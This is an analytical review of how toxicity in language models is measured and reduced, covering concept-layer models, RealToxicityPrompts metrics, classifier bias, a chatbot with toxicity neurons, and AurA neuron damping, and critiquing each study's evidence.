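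*Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) is Guide Labs' main evidence on harmful output. The developers took prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, on subjects such as explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. They suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers and copied the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" into the model's processing of the prompt. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%.

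The post doesn't report how many prompts the developers used or how they judged an answer harmful. The number of prompts may not matter much, because chance could hardly explain a fall of 51 percentage points even with only 50 prompts. The fall is much harder to interpret, because copying a refusal's activations could make the model refuse almost anything. A model that answered every question with "I cannot help with that" would score 0%. To rule this out, readers would need to know how often the edited model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how fireworks work, which the developers don't report.

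Guide Labs also gives no separate figure for suppression, so the whole improvement could come from the copied refusal. Its comparison with ordinary fine-tuning used a different model, an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on 10,000 corrective examples, so differences between the two models could explain part of the result. Guide Labs calls the test an initial evaluation and acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

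This is more than a handful of chosen examples, but it measures whether the model gives dangerous help, so it is weak evidence about concept suppression and almost no evidence about toxic language.

### Scaling, and what bypasses the concepts

Guide Labs argues that a concept layer has only small drawbacks and that its benefits grow with model size. To test this, it trained left-to-right and diffusion models of several sizes, with and without the layer. It says these models span three orders of magnitude of compute, but those with the layer used between about 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations, and Guide Labs reports no version of that model without the layer.

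The small models predicted Steerling-8B's validation loss fairly well: 2.61, compared with an actual loss of 2.72. This suggests that a developer can plan a large model of this type from small ones, but it doesn't show how much the concept layer hurt performance at the larger size. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the layer's effect either.

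Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability:

- how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts
- how independent the named and discovered parts are
- how much of each prediction passes through the concepts
- how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name

All four improved with compute in the small models, but the trends accounted for only 50% to 73% of the variation between checkpoints.

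The third measure adds up the absolute contributions of the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual to a logit, and takes the share that comes from the concepts. For Steerling-8B after mid-training, this share is 87.6%, so about 12% of the prediction bypasses the concepts. But the share combines named concepts, which a user can look up by name, with discovered ones. For example, if the named concepts contribute 0.2 to a logit, the discovered ones 6.8 and the residual 1, the share is 87.5%, but the named concepts supply only 2.5%.

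The company's example suggests that individual named concepts may contribute very little. It lists five concepts that contributed to an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock. The largest contribution is 0.017, for "Risk and Danger", and the five add up to about 0.05. No unit is given, but if these are shares of the prediction, about 95% of it came from something other than these five concepts, and switching off "Risk and Danger" would hardly change the answer.

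Ismail and colleagues originally described a model with no residual, in which every prediction has to go through concepts, and reported almost no loss of performance. In later tests on a smaller model, Guide Labs found that removing the residual substantially harmed performance. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual. The company kept the residual, which can influence the output in ways that no concept explains.

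### Labels that may not match what drives the output

A model trained to activate interpretable labels may learn to do so without using them to predict text. Training rewards Steerling-8B for activating its "insult" unit when a chunk contains an insult, and separately for predicting the right words. It could do both through leakage, where the named unit detects insults accurately but discovered units produce them.

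One of Guide Labs' own experiments shows that training a model to predict words doesn't by itself keep its concept names accurate. During training, the program sometimes replaces the model's predicted concept activations with the correct labels. In a smaller model, the developers compared doing this half the time with phasing it out completely. Language performance was the same, but Mistral's rating of how well concepts matched their names reached about 3.7 out of 5 with the labels and stalled near 2.6 when they were phased out. In Steerling-8B, the rating held at 3.77 after mid-training had phased out the correct labels, which suggests that a good match can last once the model has learned it.

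Guide Labs replies to this objection that the contributions are exact by construction. A classifier trained on an ordinary model's activations can show only that they contain information about insults. In Steerling-8B, the output layer adds the named concept to other terms, so its contribution can be calculated directly. This does rule out a reading that is unconnected to the output.

The three parts would still add up to *h* if every concept vector were random, because the residual would absorb the difference. The exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts matter. That depends on how well the training succeeded, which has to be tested by experiment.

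The arithmetic also does not establish what a unit means. Guide Labs acknowledges this by separating causal faithfulness, which concerns a unit's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the unit's name describes it. Its example is a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but turning the unit down would change more than the name suggests.

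In a human study of the concept names, eight people rated how well different names fitted lists of words typical of 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts to which Atlas assigned them. But the words came from those texts, not from Steerling-8B, so the study can't show that the model's units match the names.

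The steering phases trained the model to produce a high activation for a concept whenever the program adds that concept's vector, so a high activation afterwards shows that the model detects the added vector. They also rewarded the model for using words typical of the concept. Steering can therefore succeed in a test even if the same unit has little effect on what the model writes without steering.

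A more direct test would start with text that the model produces without steering. An experimenter could remove the insult concept's contribution wherever it is active, generate the text again, and have people judge whether the insults are gone. Removing an equally large contribution from an unrelated concept would show how much of the change could come from any disturbance of that size.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a design without predefined labels, so training never rewards a unit for merely appearing to match one. At chosen layers, the model keeps only its most active units and sets the rest to zero, which makes its activations sparse, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Someone still has to name the units afterwards from the texts that activate them, and a developer who wants a unit for insults can't be sure that the model has formed one.

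## How toxicity is measured, and the test of a chatbot with toxicity neurons

To show that editing a neuron reduces toxic language, a researcher needs prompts that sometimes lead a model to write toxic text, a way to score that text, and the unedited model's scores for comparison. The best-known prompts come from the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), in which the model gets the first half of a sentence from the web and has to continue it.

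### Where the prompts come from

Gehman and colleagues split web pages linked on Reddit into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. A random sample would have contained far fewer toxic sentences, since only 2.1% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt.

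About 22,000 prompts score at least 0.5 and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. Half of the complete sentences scored 0.5 or higher, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, over a third, come from sentences that scored as toxic. The hardest non-toxic prompts often contain an opening quotation mark or break off after words like "full of". A model's score on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often it writes toxic text in ordinary use.

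For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out that 20 tokens may not give enough context to judge a text, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment such as "ass", which triggers the classifier. Scores for longer texts tended to agree better with human ratings.

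### Average, worst case and at least once

Researchers summarise these scores in three ways. Average toxicity is the mean score of all the continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher.

Suppose there are two prompts with four continuations each, and an edit changes only one score, from 0.8 to 0.45:

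| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for prompt A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45 |
| Scores for prompt B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Average toxicity | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Probability of toxicity | 50% | 0% |

The same edit reduces toxicity by 13%, 29% or 100%, depending on the measure. Gehman and colleagues report the measures that give 29% and 100%, which focus on the worst continuations. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) instead reports the average toxicity of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. This average can stay low even if a few answers are extremely toxic.

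The probability of toxicity also depends heavily on the number of continuations. If each continuation has a probability *p* of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵. Halving *p* from 2% to 1% lowers this probability from 40% to 22%, but halving *p* from 20% to 10% lowers it only from 99.6% to 93%. On prompts that usually provoke toxic text, the measure can therefore change little even when the model improves a lot.

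GPT-2 had a probability of toxicity of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. The share of its continuations of non-toxic prompts that were toxic could be far below 48%. If all the non-toxic prompts had been equally risky, a share of 2.6% would have produced the 48% figure. The actual share was higher because the risk varies from prompt to prompt.

This dependence on sample size distorts one of the benchmark's comparisons. On non-toxic prompts, the figure was 48% for plain GPT-2 and 17% with PPLM. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it. With 10 continuations, plain GPT-2 would have scored between 23% and 48%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. PPLM probably did reduce toxicity, but perhaps by much less than the published difference.

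### The classifiers

As of October 2026, Perspective API is still running, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive will remain useful for comparing classifiers, but it can't score the new text that every steering experiment produces.

Results from different years are hard to compare even while the service is running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new version also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM,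 a widely used set of benchmarks. A researcher who compares a newly steered model with a published baseline could therefore find a large reduction that comes entirely from the change in classifier, unless both models are scored with the same version.

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API. Its developers trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so its scores reflect largely the same definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's eighteen. Other researchers fine-tune a small language model such as BERT or RoBERTa on labelled comments. These models are free to run and don't change unless someone replaces them, so their results are repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

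OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as input, so a researcher can exempt quoted text, for example. But studies that use different policies measure different things.

Direct comparisons of how often these classifiers agree would be more useful than separate accuracy figures. Welbl and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of agreement. They fine-tuned a BERT classifier on Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, had their language model generate up to four continuations, and kept the first one that BERT scored as very safe, or the safest of the four if none did. This lowered the probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, from 87% to 31% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% on non-toxic ones. The two classifiers must agree fairly often, or choosing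 by one would not lower the other's scores so much.

But agreement between classifiers trained on similar labels is weak evidence that they are right. *Optimus* (2025) tested two services against labelled data and found an average F1 score of 70% for Perspective API and 74.5% for OpenAI's service. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that get flagged, so each service flagged many harmless texts, missed many toxic ones, or both.

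### What a score of 0.7 means

Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. interpret the score as a probability. On this reading, a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more toxic. Hartmann et al. object that the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw adjusted them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic.

The two views are compatible, because a score can be a correct probability for a balanced dataset and badly wrong for almost any real one. Suppose that, in a balanced dataset, 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. If only 2% of the texts in another collection are toxic, the odds for the same score are (2 × 7) to (98 × 3), or 14 to 294, which is a probability of about 4.5%.

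When steering succeeds, toxic text becomes rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining high scores. Welbl and colleagues observed this in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic documents from its training data, filtered its output and added PPLM. Together, these measures lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 87% to 8%.

People then rated 300 texts from each version. Their toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, people judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. After that point, a further drop in the automatic score is poor evidence that a model's language has improved.

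### Profanity, dialect and polite insults

The classifiers rely too much on individual words. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so a friendly message with a swearword can be scored as toxic. But Perspective API responds to more than a list of swearwords. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on such a list, its probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%.

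Words for minority groups also cause false alarms. In one of the models that Welbl and colleagues trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A steering method could lower the toxicity score just by making the model avoid mentioning these groups.

Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to text in African-American English. In RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the likelihood that a prompt was in African-American English. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because the texts might differ in other ways.

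The human ratings by Welbl and colleagues are better evidence. They prompted the model trained on the most heavily filtered data with tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English. According to Perspective API, the probability of toxicity was 22% for the first group and 14% for the second. Human raters found no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, and standard errors about as large. With only 100 texts per group, they could have missed a small difference.

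A model changed using such a classifier can pick up the classifier's errors. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on existing non-toxic tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, GeDi, perplexity on tweets in African-American English started out about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, and was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

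The likely cause is the training labels. Crowd workers who don't know the dialect sometimes mark it as toxic, and real abuse often mentions the groups it targets. A classifier learns both patterns, so the steering method pushes the model away from the dialect and mentions of the groups as well as from abuse. A concept neuron could have the same fault if it is trained on these labels or chosen because it separates texts by them. Using a newer language model than those in the two 2021 studies wouldn't correct the labels.

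More recent work shows these errors persist. Hartmann and colleagues list studies in which Perspective API flagged harmless posts by LGBT users, reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate speech. They also describe large differences in scores between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Toxicity classifiers can also miss insults that contain no offensive words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial services on hate speech, much of it implicit, and found that Perspective API and Microsoft's service did worst on the implicit kind. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "respect" misled the classifiers even when the whole sentence was demeaning. A sentence such as "How brave of you to speak with so little education" is demeaning, though none of its words is an insult.

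A biased classifier can be misleading even when it is used only to compare a model before and after an edit. The same errors would affect both scores if the edit changed only how often the model is toxic, but steering also changes the kind of text the model writes. If suppressing an insult neuron replaces swearing with condescension, the score falls although the reader still gets insulted. If the neuron also responds to dialect, the score falls without any reduction in abuse. Both errors exaggerate the benefit, and measuring by how much requires human raters who don't know which version they are reading.

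### The chatbot with four toxicity neurons

Sun and colleagues tested CB-LLM on toxicity by fine-tuning it as a chatbot on two datasets. The toxic-chat dataset contains messages from real chatbot users with toxicity labels, and ToxicDPOqa contains harmful questions with answers. "DPO" refers to a training method that uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, so ToxicDPOqa probably supplied many of the contrasting replies.

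Two of the chatbot's four neurons detect benign and harmful queries, and the other two produce benign and toxic responses. In one example, the harmful-query neuron responds to words like "kill" and "people" as they appear in the user's question. The response neurons have to be set from outside. When the harmful-query neuron becomes active, a program set up by an operator could raise the benign-response neuron. The operator could also keep it raised all the time, in which case detection would play no part in preventing toxic replies.

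Sun and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 0.9996, or one mistake in 2,500 queries. That is suspiciously high for toxicity, because CB-LLM identified the topics of ordinary news stories correctly only 94.4% of the time, and people disagree considerably about what is toxic. Raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues had an agreement score of only 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A plausible explanation is that the two groups of queries are easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to harm. If most of the harmful queries came from ToxicDPOqa and most of the benign ones from toxic-chat, the neurons could succeed by responding to each dataset's style. Testing the chatbot on queries from a third source would settle this. The test should include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and harmful requests in mild language.

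The steerability score for the two response neurons is 0.9137, so the chatbot's responses usually match the neuron setting. This score is 83% of the way from chance to perfect, which is better than CB-LLM's result for film reviews but worse than its result for Yelp.

About one reply in twelve didn't match the intended setting, but the score combines toxic replies produced with the benign neuron raised and non-toxic replies produced with the toxic neuron raised. An operator who wants a safe chatbot needs to know how often the first kind of failure occurs. If each neuron was raised for half the replies, the benign setting's failure rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all the failures were non-toxic replies, to 17%, if they were all toxic ones.

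Sun and colleagues also don't say how many replies there were or what judged them. If the judge was a classifier trained on the same data as the chatbot, this score has the same weakness as the Yelp score.

The word "toxic" may also be misleading here. The example queries ask for help with violence, and steering is meant to keep the chatbot from giving harmful instructions. If most of the toxic replies in training gave the requested help and most of the benign ones refused, the two neurons control whether the chatbot complies. They might have little effect on whether it insults people, and Perspective API would not detect the change they do produce.

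### What the test leaves out

The study calls this a case study on toxicity reduction, but Sun and colleagues don't report a toxicity rate for the chatbot with its response neurons left alone, so the size of any reduction is unknown. They also don't compare the chatbot with the original Llama3-8B or with one instructed to decline harmful requests. If the untouched chatbot already gave benign replies to 95% of queries, raising the benign neuron might improve it only slightly. Fine-tuning could even have made the chatbot more toxic, since the training data included toxic replies, and raising the neuron might only undo part of that increase.

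The paper also reports no results on RealToxicityPrompts or another standard set of prompts. That benchmark has flaws, but it would allow a comparison with methods that damp neurons in an existing model. The appendix adds one more example of a detected query and a steered reply, but no further measurements.

Sun and colleagues also do not measure whether the chatbot's replies are fluent and relevant during the intervention. When the benign-response neuron is raised, the chatbot might answer a question about baking bread with a polite refusal, and a judge that only distinguishes benign from toxic replies would count that as a success.

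Finally, the reported detection result comes from a test set drawn from the same kind of data as the training set. Real users disguise harmful requests, spread them over several messages or write in another language. Their messages can't change the benign neuron's activation when it is fixed, but they still affect the unlabelled units, which may outweigh that neuron if enough of them make a toxic reply more likely. Testing the chatbot on known jailbreak prompts with the benign neuron raised would show how often this happens.

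### A switch that works both ways

Raising the toxic-response neuron makes the chatbot write toxic replies. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this in their conference slides, where they said they don't want models to produce harmful content and included the example only to show how easily they can control one. The example is useful evidence of control because a neuron that could only make replies more benign might just be adding refusals. That explanation is less plausible for a pair of neurons that moves replies in both directions.

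For a deployed chatbot, the same property means that safety depends on who can set the neurons' values. A company that runs the model on its own servers can hold the response neurons at fixed values and let users send only text. If it lets users control the neurons directly, they can get toxic replies without a jailbreak. So can anyone who downloads the weights, whatever the developer intended.

A developer could delete the toxic-response neuron by setting that neuron's weights to zero before publishing the model. If enough information about toxicity has leaked into the unlabelled units, they could still produce toxic replies. Even without leakage, the backbone has learned from toxic examples, and anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it on more toxic text.

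People can already fine-tune an ordinary open model to answer harmful requests, so the added danger is limited. But fine-tuning takes data, computing time and some skill, while using the switch only requires setting one number. Leaving toxic replies out of the training data would avoid the problem, but the two response neurons need them as a contrast to learn what a benign reply is.

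## Damping toxic neurons in an existing model

CB-LLM's chatbot needed toxic replies in its training data before its response neurons could control anything. Editing an ordinary model's existing neurons requires no training, only access to the weights and some sentences labelled as toxic or harmless. The hard part is finding the right neurons and turning them down without damaging their other functions.

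### Adding a concept with expert neurons

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-trained Language Models*, used expert neurons to add concepts to GPT-2's text. For each concept, they ran the model on up to 1,000 sentences that contained it and up to 1,000 that didn't. They recorded each neuron's highest activation in every sentence and ranked the neurons by how well this number separated the two groups. During generation, they held each top-ranked neuron at its average value for sentences with the concept, whatever the model was writing about.

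Very few neurons were enough to steer the text. With 60 "bird" neurons out of 414,720 in GPT-2 Large, a story that began "Once upon a time" continued with an invasion of house sparrows. With 200, it broke down into repetitions of the word "bird". These are single samples, but the same paper also reports how often GPT-2 Medium wrote "she" or "he" after openings such as "The nurse said that". Holding a median of 15 "woman" neurons made the two pronouns equally likely. In a check on the ranking, the top 30 neurons for "man" raised the probability of "he" more than lower-ranked or random groups of 30 did.

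Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff found that the method didn't work in reverse, since setting expert neurons to zero was not an effective way to remove a concept. They gave no figures for this, but the result is plausible because other parts of the network can still produce the concept.

### Scoring a neuron with AUROC

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues returned to the problem of removing a concept, in this case toxicity. They looked only at linear layers outside the attention blocks and recorded the highest value each neuron reached in a sentence, measured before the non-linear function. They scored each neuron by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

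Suppose a neuron peaks at 6 and 3 in two toxic sentences, and at 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 in five non-toxic ones. There are ten ways to pair a toxic sentence with a non-toxic one. The 6 is higher than all five non-toxic values and the 3 is higher than three of them, so the toxic sentence has the higher value in eight of the ten pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. A neuron unrelated to toxicity would score about 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

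The earlier ranking used average precision, which depends on how common the concept is among the examples. With 500 toxic sentences out of 2,500, a useless neuron would have an average precision of about 0.2. Its AUROC would be 0.5 whatever the proportion of toxic sentences, so 0.5 is a natural boundary between experts and other neurons.

A high AUROC is evidence that a neuron detects toxicity, but it doesn't show that changing the neuron would make the model's text less toxic. The score may also reflect other differences between the toxic and non-toxic sentences, such as length. A neuron's highest activation tends to be larger in a longer sentence because there are more values to choose from, so if the toxic sentences were longer on average, many neurons would seem to detect toxicity when they only reflected length.

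### Zeroing, uniform damping and AurA

Suau and colleagues compared three edits:

- Zeroing sets the *k* highest-scoring neurons to 0.
- Uniform damping multiplies the *k* highest-scoring neurons by the same factor, such as 0.5.
- AurA multiplies every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by its own factor, 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5).

For the neuron in the example, AurA's factor is 1 − 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4, so a value of 6 becomes 2.4. An AUROC of 0.51 gives a factor of 0.98, which leaves the neuron almost unchanged, and a perfect detector gets a factor of 0. Neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or lower keep their values. The best experts in the tested models had AUROCs of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, which give factors of roughly 0.3 to 0.2.

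AurA has no settings to tune, whereas zeroing requires choosing *k* and uniform damping requires choosing both *k* and the factor. AurA also adds no computation during generation. Each neuron's value before the non-linear function is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a developer can multiply the weights and constant by the neuron's damping factor once and save the altered model.

On MPT-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, the three edits gave these results:

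| Edit | Neurons edited | Reduction in toxicity | Change in perplexity (from 5.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Best *k* | 1.1× | +0.06 |
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Above 1,000 |
| Uniform damping, best factor | Best *k* | 2.3× | +0.92 |
| Uniform damping, best factor | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Above 1,000 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8× | +0.34 |

Uniform damping with both settings tuned reduced toxicity more than AurA did, but it also raised perplexity more. AurA's advantage is that it gets a comparable result without a search for settings.

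### Why zeroing many neurons wrecks the model

A neuron unrelated to toxicity will still have an AUROC slightly above 0.5 about half the time. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, the standard error for such a neuron is about 0.014, so a score of 0.51 or 0.52 is weak evidence that a neuron is related to toxicity. Suau and colleagues searched 655,360 neurons in MPT-7B. If most of these are unrelated to toxicity, zeroing every neuron above 0.5 switches off hundreds of thousands that the model needs for grammar, facts and topic. AurA reduces the outputs of these neurons by only a few percent.

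Even a real expert neuron carries information about more than insults. Later layers have learned to work with its usual range of values, and setting it to zero removes everything it conveys about the context, while damping only weakens this information. On MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the output of each neuron left perplexity largely unchanged for up to about 4,000 neurons.

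Models also depend on some neurons far more than others. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) argues that disrupting a handful of critical neurons can make syntax, meaning and word prediction fail together. Selecting neurons by AUROC doesn't guard against choosing one of these, because AUROC measures only what a neuron detects, not how much the model depends on it.

A damaged model may get a perfect toxicity score. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) tested scaled activations in several models and found that medium strength gave the best balance between reducing toxicity and keeping the text coherent. In one setting, toxicity fell to zero only because the output was incoherent, and perplexity rose by 9,275.

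*SGM* (2025) adapts AurA to models that process both images and text, and damps only neurons whose AUROC exceeds a chosen threshold. This leaves the hundreds of thousands of marginal neurons unchanged, but it reintroduces a setting to tune.

### Results by model

Suau and colleagues tested seven models on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity figure below is the probability of toxicity over 25 continuations, according to a RoBERTa classifier. They measured the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. When zeroing neurons, they chose the number that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2 points.

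| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity, unedited | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
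| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA lowered toxicity in every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. On the Falcon and MPT models, it raised perplexity by 3% to 6% and clearly beat zeroing.

The gain was smallest on GPT2-XL. Its best toxicity neurons were weaker detectors than those of any other model, so AurA damped them less.

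On Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, zeroing reduced toxicity much more than AurA. On Mistral, it also raised perplexity less. The abstract of *Whispering Experts* reports AurA's results on Mistral, a 2.2-fold reduction in toxicity with a 0.72-point increase in perplexity. Zeroing achieved a 3.7-fold reduction on the same model with a 0.54-point increase. The setting for zeroing was chosen on the toxicity benchmark itself, which gave it an advantage, but anyone who deploys a model can also try several settings.

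Both methods raised Llama 2's perplexity considerably, from 5.98 to 7.96 with AurA, an increase of 33%, and to 7.92 with zeroing. These increases fall within the 2-point limit, but that limit is generous for a model that starts below 6.

Suau and colleagues suspect that the models' architecture explains these exceptions. In Llama 2 and Mistral, a feed-forward neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and AurA damps each separately. If AurA applies a factor of 0.5 to both and the gate is positive, the product falls to a quarter or less, so AurA may damp these neurons more than its formula suggests. This might contribute to Llama 2's loss of fluency, but it doesn't explain why zeroing worked so well in both models.

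### How far to trust the reduction

The random-neuron control is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. In five runs, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in MPT-7B by half, and perplexity rose while toxicity hardly changed. They conclude that the selected experts generate toxicity. A stricter control would damp neurons that detect something related but harmless, such as informal language or strong emotion. If that lowered toxicity just as much, damping the experts might only be shifting the model toward an encyclopedic style, not acting on abuse in particular.

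The classifier's scores may also make the method look more effective than it is. The classifier was trained on data from the Jigsaw competitions, and the 2,500 sentences used to find the experts came from the first of those competitions, so damping a neuron that responds to a labelling error could look like an improvement.

The HONEST benchmark counts completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms, so it doesn't depend on Jigsaw's labels. AurA lowered this score by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, which supports the claim that the models became less abusive, though by a smaller amount. The smaller effect may come from HONEST's short, simple prompts as much as from the different measure.

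The improvement also depended on the prompt. AurA lowered the toxicity figure by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3 on non-toxic prompts and 1.1 to 1.5 on toxic ones. Some of this gap arises because a prompt counts toward the figure if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. On toxic prompts, Falcon-7B's figure fell from 0.737 to 0.522. If all these prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 5.2% to 2.9%, a factor of 1.8. The same calculation for non-toxic prompts gives a factor of 3.7, so AurA still seems to help less when the prompt is toxic.

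Suau and colleagues also had people compare the edited and unedited models. Each model continued 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts, and five people judged each pair of continuations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they preferred one version. In the rest, they rated the two as equal.

| Model | AurA less toxic | Original less toxic | AurA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
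| GPT2-XL | 28 | 23 | 29 | 30 |
| Falcon-7B | 44 | 10 | 8 | 23 |
| Falcon-40B | 34 | 15 | 14 | 28 |
| MPT-7B | 36 | 12 | 15 | 34 |
| MPT-30B | 31 | 13 | 16 | 22 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37 | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Average | 35 | 14 | 14 | 32 |

The ratings confirm that AurA reduced toxicity in six of the seven models. They don't show that the continuations were about half as toxic, as the paper describes them, because raters judged which version was more toxic, not by how much. For GPT2-XL, the difference between 28% and 23% could easily be chance. The paper marks this result as statistically significant, but it tested only whether the three possible answers were equally common, and they weren't, because raters chose "equal" most often.

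### What the edits cost

Readers judged the edited text less coherent than the original more than twice as often as they judged it more coherent. With Llama 2, they found the original more coherent in half of all pairs and the edited version more coherent in 7%. Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia rose by only 12%, but readers still preferred the original's coherence by 39% to 10%, so this measure doesn't reflect much of the damage.

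Suau and colleagues suggest that coherence suffers because the edited model avoids toxic continuations. A polite reply to an abusive opening can look out of place. But the edited text was less toxic in only 39% of the cases where raters found it less coherent, so avoiding toxic continuations can't account for most of them.

They also tested the models on five question-answering tasks without giving worked examples. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. All scores are percentages.

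| Model | Average, unedited | AurA | TriviaQA, unedited | AurA | TruthfulQA, unedited | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.9 | 38.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.4 | 48.0 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 56.9 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 41.6 | 46.9 |
| MPT-7B | 47.9 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 18.1 | 33.4 | 38.2 |
| MPT-30B | 55.2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52.9 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
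| Mistral-7B | 57.3 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 42.6 | 45.1 |

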